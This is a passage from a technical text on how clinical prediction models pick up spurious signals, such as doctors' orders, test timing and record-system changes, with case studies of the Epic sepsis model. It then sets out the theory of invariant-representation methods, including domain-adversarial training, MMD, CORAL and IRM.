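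The error can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, 6% would die if treated in intensive care, and 95% receive intensive care. The death rate in the records is then 0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7%, which is below the 10.9% average among the patients in Caruana and colleagues' data. A model fitted to such records would rank asthmatic patients among the safest to send home, where their death rate would be 20%.

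The project's researchers knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed 14,199 patients from the project with a more flexible model that people can still read:

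log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to the data, showing how much one feature adds to the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the network from the 1990s had probably learned the chest pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning method had not produced a rule about it.

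The model also assigned a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors presumably skipped the test for patients who looked well.

With a readable model, a doctor can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Retraining without the asthma feature is less reliable, because the model may use related features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease instead. As with chest drains, comparing hospitals might not expose the problem, since the relation between asthma and survival could hold at every hospital until one used the model to decide who receives intensive care.

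### The timing of laboratory tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how much doctors' decisions to order tests reveal about patients' survival. Using the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year, they measured how well each of 272 laboratory tests predicted whether a patient was alive three years later. For 233 of the tests, simply having an order was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included routine check-up tests such as cholesterol, patients with an order were more likely to survive.

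The researchers then compared a test's result and its timing as predictors, where timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of that kind. At least one of result and timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal when tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among those tested at 4 pm, even if the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is very ill. Survival differed even more with the interval between tests. It was 78.9% for patients with a normal count who had last been tested less than a day earlier, but above 95% for those with an abnormal count who had last been tested at least a year earlier.

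Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time, whereas a doctor or a larger model would combine many results, so these comparisons do not mean that laboratory results are generally less useful than timestamps. Part of the effect of the hour may also be biological, since some blood values vary over the day. Whether the patient was in a hospital bed or at a clinic explained some, but not all, of the association between hour and survival.

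### A change of record system

Patient records can change when a hospital replaces its software, as well as when doctors change their habits. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, studied how prediction models performed when Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008. The old system, CareVue, stored heart rate under item number 211, and the new one, MetaVision, stored it under 220045. A model trained on the old item numbers therefore had no heart rate for patients admitted after the change, even when staff had measured it.

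The public version of this hospital's data, MIMIC-III, hides the dates of care, so most researchers trained and tested on a random mixture of years. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years for 21,877 intensive-care stays. They trained models to predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data, using all earlier years for training and the next year for testing. They did this once with the 181 raw laboratory and vital-sign items, and once after clinical experts grouped the items into 68 concepts, so that both heart-rate numbers became one feature. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year, 2003, to any later year.

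| Model | Raw items | Clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a similar network that handles missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Testing on a random mixture of years hid most of the drop in performance on later years. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on mixed years but averaged 0.76 on later years. When the items were grouped into clinical concepts, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on mixed years and averaged 0.85 on later years. Grouping therefore helped somewhat even without a shift, presumably because it combines sparse measurements of the same quantity.

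Automatic alternatives to the experts' grouping worked less well. Compressing the raw items with principal component analysis gave worse results than using them unchanged. Grouping the items by matching their written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover. The experts' grouping is in effect a hand-built invariant representation, and it worked because people knew which items meant the same thing. Experts would have to redo the grouping for another record system. Researchers have since compared training methods across groups of years in MIMIC-IV, the database's successor.

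A heart rate of 140 presumably meant the same for a patient in 2009 as in 2007, so this failure came mainly from how the hospital stored information. Grouping the items does not remove doctors' habits from the data. For each hour, Nestor and colleagues' models also received an indicator of whether anyone had taken each measurement and the time since it was last taken. This is a common way to handle missing values, and it gives the model direct information about which measurements doctors order and when.

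### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sells a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic's record software covers 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version of the sepsis model was a logistic regression that Epic developed on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Its inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics.

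In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, it flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's response that a higher threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases.

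The 2021 study did not identify spurious features as the cause of the low score, because it did not test which inputs the model relied on. It also differed from Epic's own evaluation in more than the hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between the two results to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria instead. A model can score worse under a new definition even if every feature keeps its relation to the disease.

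A comparison of nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several other conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with far more variation between hospitals than chance would explain.

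Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, came closer to testing whether the model relied on doctors' actions. They evaluated it on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, varying which of its scores they counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted all scores up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. By then, doctors had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test in 85% of the sepsis cases. The AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before any such order.

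Part of the last drop is unrelated to doctors' suspicions, because less information is available early in a stay and a shorter period gives the model fewer chances to produce a high score. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's loss came from its use of orders and treatments. The estimate is rough because the two models differed in other ways, but it is the best evidence that the Epic model depended on what clinicians had already done.

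Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Its performance also remained good when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. At Michigan, this restriction lowered the second version's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.80, whereas the first version had fallen to chance level there in the earlier study.

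This is a real improvement, but we can't tell how much of it came from relying less on doctors' actions, because Epic had also changed the type of model and all four health systems had adjusted it to their own past patients. The definition of sepsis still required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out untreated cases. The live alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis, although the rate of sepsis did not noticeably change. The alert burden remained high, and with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

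Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, removed two of these complications by testing the second version without local adjustment and with its scores hidden from clinicians, at three Boston-area hospitals. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86, so local adjustment does not seem necessary for a good result on this measure. But the measure uses hindsight, because it takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. When they instead tested every hour whether the current scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

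### The cost of ignoring what doctors did

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating orders, timing and treatments as noise, although a developer could leave them out of a model. A test order at 4 am reflects a doctor's examination of the patient and years of experience, which often appear nowhere else in the record. For 127 of the 210 tests with a pair of measurements to analyse, timing and results together predicted survival better than either did alone. But the researchers warn that a model built on timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because routines differ elsewhere.

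Kamran and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how much performance a model loses without orders in one case. Before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model without orders had an AUROC 0.02 below the Epic model's, but its AUROC was 0.04 higher before doctors had ordered anything, when a warning would have been most useful. The loss could be much larger for predicting long-term survival, where timing carries so much information.

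Completely removing information about which tests doctors ordered is also difficult. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that estimates every missing laboratory value before making a prediction, but reports that this information remains partly accessible. Free-text notes raise a similar problem because they reflect who wrote them, and some researchers have tried to make predictions that do not depend on the caregiver.

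Whether to remove a feature depends on what the prediction is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the pneumonia model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the care they receive, but must be corrected before it can guide treatment. Stability across hospitals is not enough to decide whether to keep a feature. A blood culture order, like a chest drain, is probably a stable sign of disease at most hospitals, but it comes too late for an early warning. The time of day of a blood test depends more on local routine, so a method that keeps only stable relations might discard it, even though it helps predict survival at the hospital where the model was built.

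## Theory of methods that hide the environment from the representation

A network cannot use the hospital as a shortcut if its last layer receives no information about which hospital a patient came from. The oldest methods for learning invariant representations follow directly from this idea. They train the earlier layers so that the representation has the same distribution in every environment. For two hospitals, the goal is

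P₁(Φ(X)) = P₂(Φ(X))

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, asked when a classifier trained in one environment can work in another, and argued that a good representation is crucial. Their setting was domain adaptation. In clinical prediction, this would mean having diagnoses from one hospital and only unlabelled records from the other. Developers can also use these methods for domain generalization, by matching the distribution of representations across several training hospitals. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, distinguish matching P(Φ(X)), the distribution over all patients, from matching P(Φ(X) | Y), the distribution within each outcome class. The choice matters a great deal when disease rates differ between hospitals.

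### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, match the distributions by adding a second classifier to the network, which then has three parts:

- The feature extractor, with parameters θ_f, turns the input into the representation Φ(X).
- The label classifier, with parameters θ_y, predicts the outcome from Φ(X).
- The environment classifier, with parameters θ_d, predicts from the same Φ(X) which environment the patient came from.

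Let L_y be the average loss of the label classifier on patients with known outcomes, and L_d the loss of the environment classifier, averaged within each hospital and then added up. The combined loss is

E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − α L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

where α sets how much weight the developer gives to hiding the environment. Training looks for the θ_f and θ_y that make E small and the θ_d that makes it large. Because of the minus sign, a large E means an accurate environment classifier. Each training step goes as follows:

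1. The network computes Φ(X) and both predictions for a batch of patients from both hospitals.
2. The label classifier's parameters move in the direction that reduces L_y.
3. The environment classifier's parameters move in the direction that reduces L_d.
4. The feature extractor's parameters move in the direction that reduces L_y but increases L_d. With learning rate μ, the update is θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − α ∂L_d/∂θ_f).

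Standard training software would add the two gradients in step 4, which would make the hospitals easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues therefore insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the environment classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so the rest of the software can stay as it is. After training, the developer discards the environment classifier.

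Even if the environment classifier performs at chance, the representation may still contain information about the hospital that a more powerful classifier could find. A common measure of this remaining information is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a new classifier trained to tell the environments apart. It is 0 when the new classifier performs at chance and 2 when it is always right.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and CORAL

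A developer can also do without the second classifier and add a direct measure of the difference between the two distributions to the loss. One such measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the average values of a function f under the two distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = sup (E_P[f] − E_Q[f]), over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1

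The functions come from a set determined by a kernel k(z, u), which measures how similar two representations z and u are. The limit on ‖f‖ stops the difference from growing just because f is multiplied by a large number. The kernel also makes it unnecessary to search for f, because

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(z, u)]

where z and z′ are two random patients from the first hospital and u and u′ two from the second. The value is large when patients resemble others at their own hospital more than those at the other. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate, which replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of different patients.

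The differences that MMD detects depend on the kernel. With k(z, u) = zu for a single feature, MMD² is the squared difference between the two means, so it misses any difference in spread. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) uses characteristic kernels, for which the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method minimizes L_y + α Σ MMD², summed over the last three layers of an image network because later layers tend to be more specific to the training data.

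CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. For a representation with d features and covariance matrices C₁ and C₂, Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, add the penalty

L_CORAL = ‖C₁ − C₂‖²_F / (4d²)

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. This formula ignores the means, so it would miss a scanner that added the same constant to a feature for every patient. Later versions often match the means as well, by adding a multiple of ‖m₁ − m₂‖², where m₁ and m₂ are the mean representations. Even then, two distributions can have equal means and covariances but different shapes. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limitation but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

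None of these penalties is useful alone. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could make the CORAL loss zero by mapping every patient to the same point, which would leave nothing to predict from. The outcome loss L_y prevents this at the hospital where the diagnoses are known. Researchers still use both adversarial and distance-based penalties, sometimes together. *Domain-Invariant Feature Learning for Patient-Level Phenotype Prediction from Single-Cell Data* combines one of each to predict disease from the gene activity of patients' cells.

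### A bound on error at a new hospital

The usual justification for matching distributions is a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let S be the hospital with known diagnoses, T the new hospital, H the set of classifiers under consideration, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) the error rates of a classifier h. Then for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

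In words, the error at the new hospital is at most the error at the training hospital, plus a term for how different the two hospitals' patients look, plus the lowest total error that any one classifier could achieve across both hospitals:

λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)], over all h in H

Two classifiers in H may disagree with each other at different rates at S and at T. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of classifiers. Estimating d requires no diagnoses, so a developer can use unlabelled records, and the margin of error shrinks as the number of records grows.

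To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a patient at T, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement at T. That rate is at most ½ d higher than at S. The two can disagree at S only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

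Matching methods aim to reduce the first two terms. They cannot control λ, because measuring it requires diagnoses from the new hospital. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, prove that replacing X with a representation Φ(X) can never increase d or reduce λ. Training can therefore lower the two terms the developer can measure while λ increases.

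*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, restated here with a laboratory value. At one hospital the value is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and patients above −½ are ill. At the other it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and patients below 1½ are ill. The rule "ill between −½ and 1½" is always right at both. A representation that adds 1 to the values at the first hospital and subtracts 1 at the second gives both the same even distribution from 0 to 1, but a value above ½ now means illness at the first hospital and health at the second. Any classifier that uses this representation is wrong about each value at exactly one hospital, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

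The scanner mark in the three-hospital example causes the same kind of failure. At each of hospitals A, B and C, half the patients have a mark, so a representation that contains only the mark has the same distribution everywhere, as does one that contains only the opacity. Training selects the mark because it gives a lower outcome loss, and the model then fails at C. Adding unlabelled images from C would not help, because the change appears in them only as a difference in how often the mark and the opacity agree, and a representation that contains only one of the two does not record this. Johansson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which two measurements both predict perfectly at the training hospital, but at the new hospital one is always right and the other always wrong. They conclude that no method can choose between such measurements without further assumptions.

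### Hospitals with different prevalence

In these examples the disease was equally common at every hospital. When prevalence differs, perfect matching causes errors even if the input contains enough information to diagnose every patient correctly.

Let pᵢ be the prevalence at hospital i. If Φ(X) has the same distribution at two hospitals, any yes-or-no classifier that uses it flags the same share r of patients at both. At hospital i, the flagged share minus the ill share equals the false positives minus the false negatives, as shares of all patients. The error rate is the false positives plus the false negatives, so it cannot be smaller than |r − pᵢ|. Adding the two hospitals gives

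error₁ + error₂ ≥ |r − p₁| + |r − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

With prevalences of 10% and 30%, the two error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, however the developer divides the error between them.

| Share flagged at both hospitals | Lowest possible error where 10% are ill | Lowest possible error where 30% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% |

If the classifier flags 20% of patients at each hospital, at least half of the flagged patients at the first are healthy, and it misses at least a third of the ill patients at the second.

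When two hospitals have different rates of illness, a correct diagnosis is evidence about which hospital a patient came from. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher at the second hospital and both have the same number of patients, guessing the second hospital for everyone who is ill and the first for everyone else would be right 60% of the time. The penalty for revealing the hospital therefore also penalizes an accurate diagnosis.

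The gap can be much larger in real data. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images had a pneumonia label. With perfect matching, a model's error rates on the two sets of images would sum to at least 33 percentage points. A model that labels every image negative for pneumonia has a sum of 35.4, so the matched model could improve on it by at most 2.4 points.

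*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the same inequality for groups of people who differ in an attribute such as race or gender. It also gives a case in which the errors sum to exactly the difference in prevalence, so no stronger bound holds in general.

In practice, matching is only approximate. If the classifier flags shares r₁ and r₂, the same argument gives a minimum total error of |p₁ − p₂| − |r₁ − r₂|, so imperfect matching leaves room for a better model. Zhao and colleagues prove a related bound that depends on how well the representations match:

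ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y) − d_JS(Φ))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term compares the outcomes at the two hospitals, and the second compares the representations. The bound holds when the outcomes differ at least as much as the representations do. It is much looser than the simple argument: for prevalences of 10% and 30% under perfect matching, the bound is only 2.3 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match representations and minimize training error are "fundamentally flawed" when outcome rates differ.

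Experiments with handwritten digits are consistent with the theory. When Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to digit datasets with different label frequencies, accuracy in the new environment rose quickly and then gradually fell, even as training accuracy kept improving. The datasets also differed in style, so label frequencies may not have been the only cause. Johansson and colleagues better isolated the effect of label frequencies by using the same dataset for both environments and removing some digits from the second. The more digits they removed, the worse the domain-adversarial model did. But when they refitted only the classifier, using labels from the second environment, it did almost as well as a model trained there from the start. The representation still contained the information needed to tell the digits apart, but the classes were no longer aligned between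 environments.

For the same reason, the prevalence argument does not limit the AUROC at each hospital. Suppose a risk score is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at both hospitals, and the ill patients are those with the top 10% of scores at the first and the top 30% at the second. The AUROC is 1 at both. But a patient with a score of 0.8 is healthy at the first hospital and ill at the second, so each hospital needs its own threshold. A study that reports only AUROC could miss the errors that a shared threshold would cause.

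Johansson and colleagues argue that matching representations across hospitals is often unnecessary. If every kind of patient at the new hospital also appears in the training data, and the same findings carry the same risk, a developer can instead give more weight to training patients of the kinds common at the new hospital. This is hard to apply to raw medical images because images from different hospitals barely overlap, as shown by networks that can tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from.

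### Matching within each outcome class

The main reply to the prevalence argument is to compare ill patients only with ill patients, and healthy ones only with healthy ones:

P₁(Φ(X) | Y = y) = P₂(Φ(X) | Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

A developer can do this by computing the MMD or CORAL penalty separately for each outcome class, or by training a separate environment classifier for each. A classifier that uses such a representation has the same sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) at both hospitals. Fairness researchers call this equalized odds, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) explains. The total share of flagged patients can now differ between hospitals, which allows a perfect diagnosis.

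This version also handles the scanner mark correctly. The share of ill patients with a mark differs between A and B, so the penalty discourages encoding the mark. The opacity is equally common within each class at both hospitals, so the representation can encode it without penalty.

Matching within classes does not make predicted probabilities transferable, so the developer still has to correct them for prevalence.

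The method requires each patient's diagnosis in every environment. These diagnoses are usually available for the training hospitals, but in domain adaptation they are missing for the new hospital. If the developer substitutes the model's own predictions, ill patients from one hospital may be aligned with healthy patients from the other, which *DIRL* (2020) calls cross-label matching. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), the conditions under which developers could align outcome rates without labels from the new environment were an open problem. Rare outcomes are difficult to handle even when labels exist. A batch of 64 NIH X-rays would contain less than one pneumonia case on average, while the usual MMD estimate needs at least two, so the developer would have to sample ill patients more often.

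The central assumption is that some useful part of the input looks the same in ill patients everywhere, and the same in healthy patients everywhere. This must also be true at the new hospital, and matching the training hospitals cannot guarantee that. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, point out that a feature can be stable in every training environment and still change in a new one. For example, if hospitals A and B had both marked 80% of their ill patients, this method would have kept the mark.

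The assumption that the representation has the same distribution within each class at every hospital is most plausible when the disease produces the findings and the hospitals differ mainly in equipment and prevalence. For example, a model might recognize tumour tissue on slides from laboratories that stain them differently but serve patients with a similar mix of tumour types and stages. A representation of the tissue's structure could then satisfy the assumption, even if one laboratory receives more tumours.

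It fails when "ill" covers different patients at different hospitals. Pneumonia is likely to look worse in an inpatient too unstable to leave the ward than in an outpatient. Matching the two groups would penalize information about the size of the opacity, a legitimate sign of disease. The healthy class can differ too, since patients without sepsis at a cancer centre have more abnormal results than those at a general hospital. Differences in labelling have the same effect, as when one hospital counts every report of possible pneumonia as a case and another counts only confirmed ones.

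Predicting an outcome from its causes also violates the assumption. Suppose that 5% of patients under 70 and 20% of older patients die at each of two hospitals, but older patients make up 20% of admissions at the first and 60% at the second. Age has the same relation to risk at both hospitals. Yet among the patients who died, 50% were older at the first and 86% at the second, so matching within classes would penalize the use of age, as would matching over all patients.

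Some datasets don't allow matching across environments within a class. In the early COVID-19 collections, for example, positive and negative images came from separate sources, so neither class contained patients from two environments.

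## Theory of methods that seek one classifier for every environment

In the example of hospital deaths, matching representations penalized age, even though older patients ran the same risk at both hospitals. Another family of methods compares how the representation relates to the outcome. It requires patients with the same representation to have the same average outcome everywhere:

E₁[Y | Φ(X) = z] = E₂[Y | Φ(X) = z], for every value z that occurs at both hospitals

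Age passes this test regardless of how many older patients each hospital admits. The scanner mark fails because patients with a mark are more often ill at hospital B than at hospital A. The opacity passes only if the disease is equally common at every hospital. When prevalence differs, the probability that a patient with an opacity is ill also differs, and the test rejects a legitimate sign of disease. A developer can prevent this by weighting the training patients so that ill patients make up the same share at each hospital.

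### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from a statistical method for finding causes, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, developed for data from several environments. If a set of variables consists of all the direct causes of an outcome and nothing else, the distribution of the outcome given those variables stays the same when something acts on any variable except the outcome itself. The method works backwards from this fact and looks for sets of variables whose relation to the outcome is stable. In the linear version, a set S is stable if

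Y = μ + Σ γⱼXⱼ + ε, summed over the variables j in S

holds in every environment with the same μ, the same coefficients γⱼ and the same distribution of the noise ε, which must be independent of the variables in S. The search has three steps:

1. Test every subset of the input variables, including the empty one, for stability.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

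Suppose that an exposure X₁ has variance 10 at one hospital and 20 at another. At both, the severity of disease is Y = X₁ + noise of variance 10, and a laboratory value is X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, the four possible subsets give these results:

| Variables used | Coefficients, first hospital | Coefficients, second hospital | Error variance, first and second | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
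| None | – | – | 20 and 30 | No |
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | Yes |
| Laboratory value | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 and 0.97 | No |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 | Yes |

The exposure is the only variable in both stable subsets, so the method reports the exposure alone. The laboratory value is an effect of the disease, but the two variables together still have a stable relation to the disease because both hospitals use the same assay. The third step protects against this kind of coincidence.

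Peters and colleagues propose two tests of stability. The first fits a regression to data from all environments except one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. The second test also extends to yes-or-no outcomes.

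If each test wrongly rejects a stable set with probability at most α, the variables the method reports are all true causes with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the set of true causes is stable. Unless the test wrongly rejects that set, it stays on the list, so no variable outside it can belong to every remaining subset. The method is cautious, and with only one environment it reports nothing because the empty set passes.

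The guarantee assumes that the environment does not directly affect the outcome, as it would if one hospital used a broader definition of sepsis. According to Peters and colleagues, when this assumption fails, the method usually misses causes rather than reporting false ones. In its basic form, the guarantee also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

The search does not scale to images, partly because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and the 68 clinical concepts in Nestor and colleagues' intensive-care data have about 3 × 10²⁰. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first selecting a few promising variables, which could make the search feasible for patient records. Arjovsky and colleagues point out a more basic problem with images, which is that causal relations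 hold between the things in the picture, not between its pixels. An opacity can appear anywhere in the lungs, so no fixed subset of pixels represents it. Even if one did, a method that reports only causes would leave the opacity out, because it is an effect of pneumonia.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces the subset of variables with a learned representation. Let Rᵉ(f) be the average loss of a predictor f in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues define a representation Φ as giving an invariant predictor if one last layer w is the best possible one on top of Φ in every environment. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this is equivalent to the condition at the start of this section, because the best prediction for patients with representation z is their average outcome. IRM looks for the most useful representation with this property:

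minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimize Rᵉ(v∘Φ) over all last layers v, for every training environment e

At hospitals A and B, the constraint excludes the mark alone. It also excludes the mark and opacity together, because a patient with an opacity and no mark is ill with probability 0.43 at A and 0.25 at B. The opacity alone satisfies the constraint, as does a representation that is the same for every patient. IRM selects the opacity because it has the lower loss.

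This problem is hard to solve directly, since checking a single candidate Φ means finding the best last layer for each hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ(X) is the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it.

- Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary training loss. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM.
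- The derivative measures how the loss at hospital e would change if all predictions grew slightly. It is positive if the predictions there are too extreme and negative if they are too cautious. At zero, no rescaling would improve them.
- λ sets how much the developer is willing to increase the training loss to make the predictor invariant.

The penalty uses the derivative because it changes smoothly. The distance between w and the best last layer for each hospital would be a more obvious penalty, but it jumps abruptly at the solution that training should find, because the best last layer uses an ever larger weight as the representation's dependence on a spurious variable approaches zero. The formula fixes w at 1 because training could otherwise shrink the penalty without changing any prediction, by scaling w up and Φ down by the same factor.

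### The regression example

The linear example from the first section, where the exposure and the noise in Y both have variance σ², shows how the penalty works. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In a regression on both variables, the coefficient on the exposure changes from 0.09 to 0.05 and the coefficient on the laboratory value changes from 0.91 to 0.95. In a regression on the laboratory value alone, the coefficient changes from 0.95 to 0.98. Only regression on the exposure alone gives the same coefficient, 1, in both environments.

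Invariant causal prediction fails here because the error variance differs between environments, even for the exposure. IRM allows this difference because it requires only the average outcome to be stable.

For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is −2E[(Y − f)f], where f is the prediction. If f = X₁, then Y − f is the noise in Y, which is independent of X₁, so the derivative is zero for any σ². The table compares this predictor with the best one on the pooled data and with one that always predicts zero.

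| Predictor | Mean squared error, σ² = 10 | Mean squared error, σ² = 20 | Derivative, σ² = 10 | Derivative, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.06X₁ + 0.94X₂ | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

No other linear predictor has zero penalty in both environments. For f = aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is zero when

σ²[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] = b²

The right side does not depend on σ², so the equation can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if both sides are zero. This requires b = 0 and either a = 0 or a = 1. Of these two solutions, a = 1, which predicts from X₁ alone, has the lower loss, so minimizing the loss term selects it.

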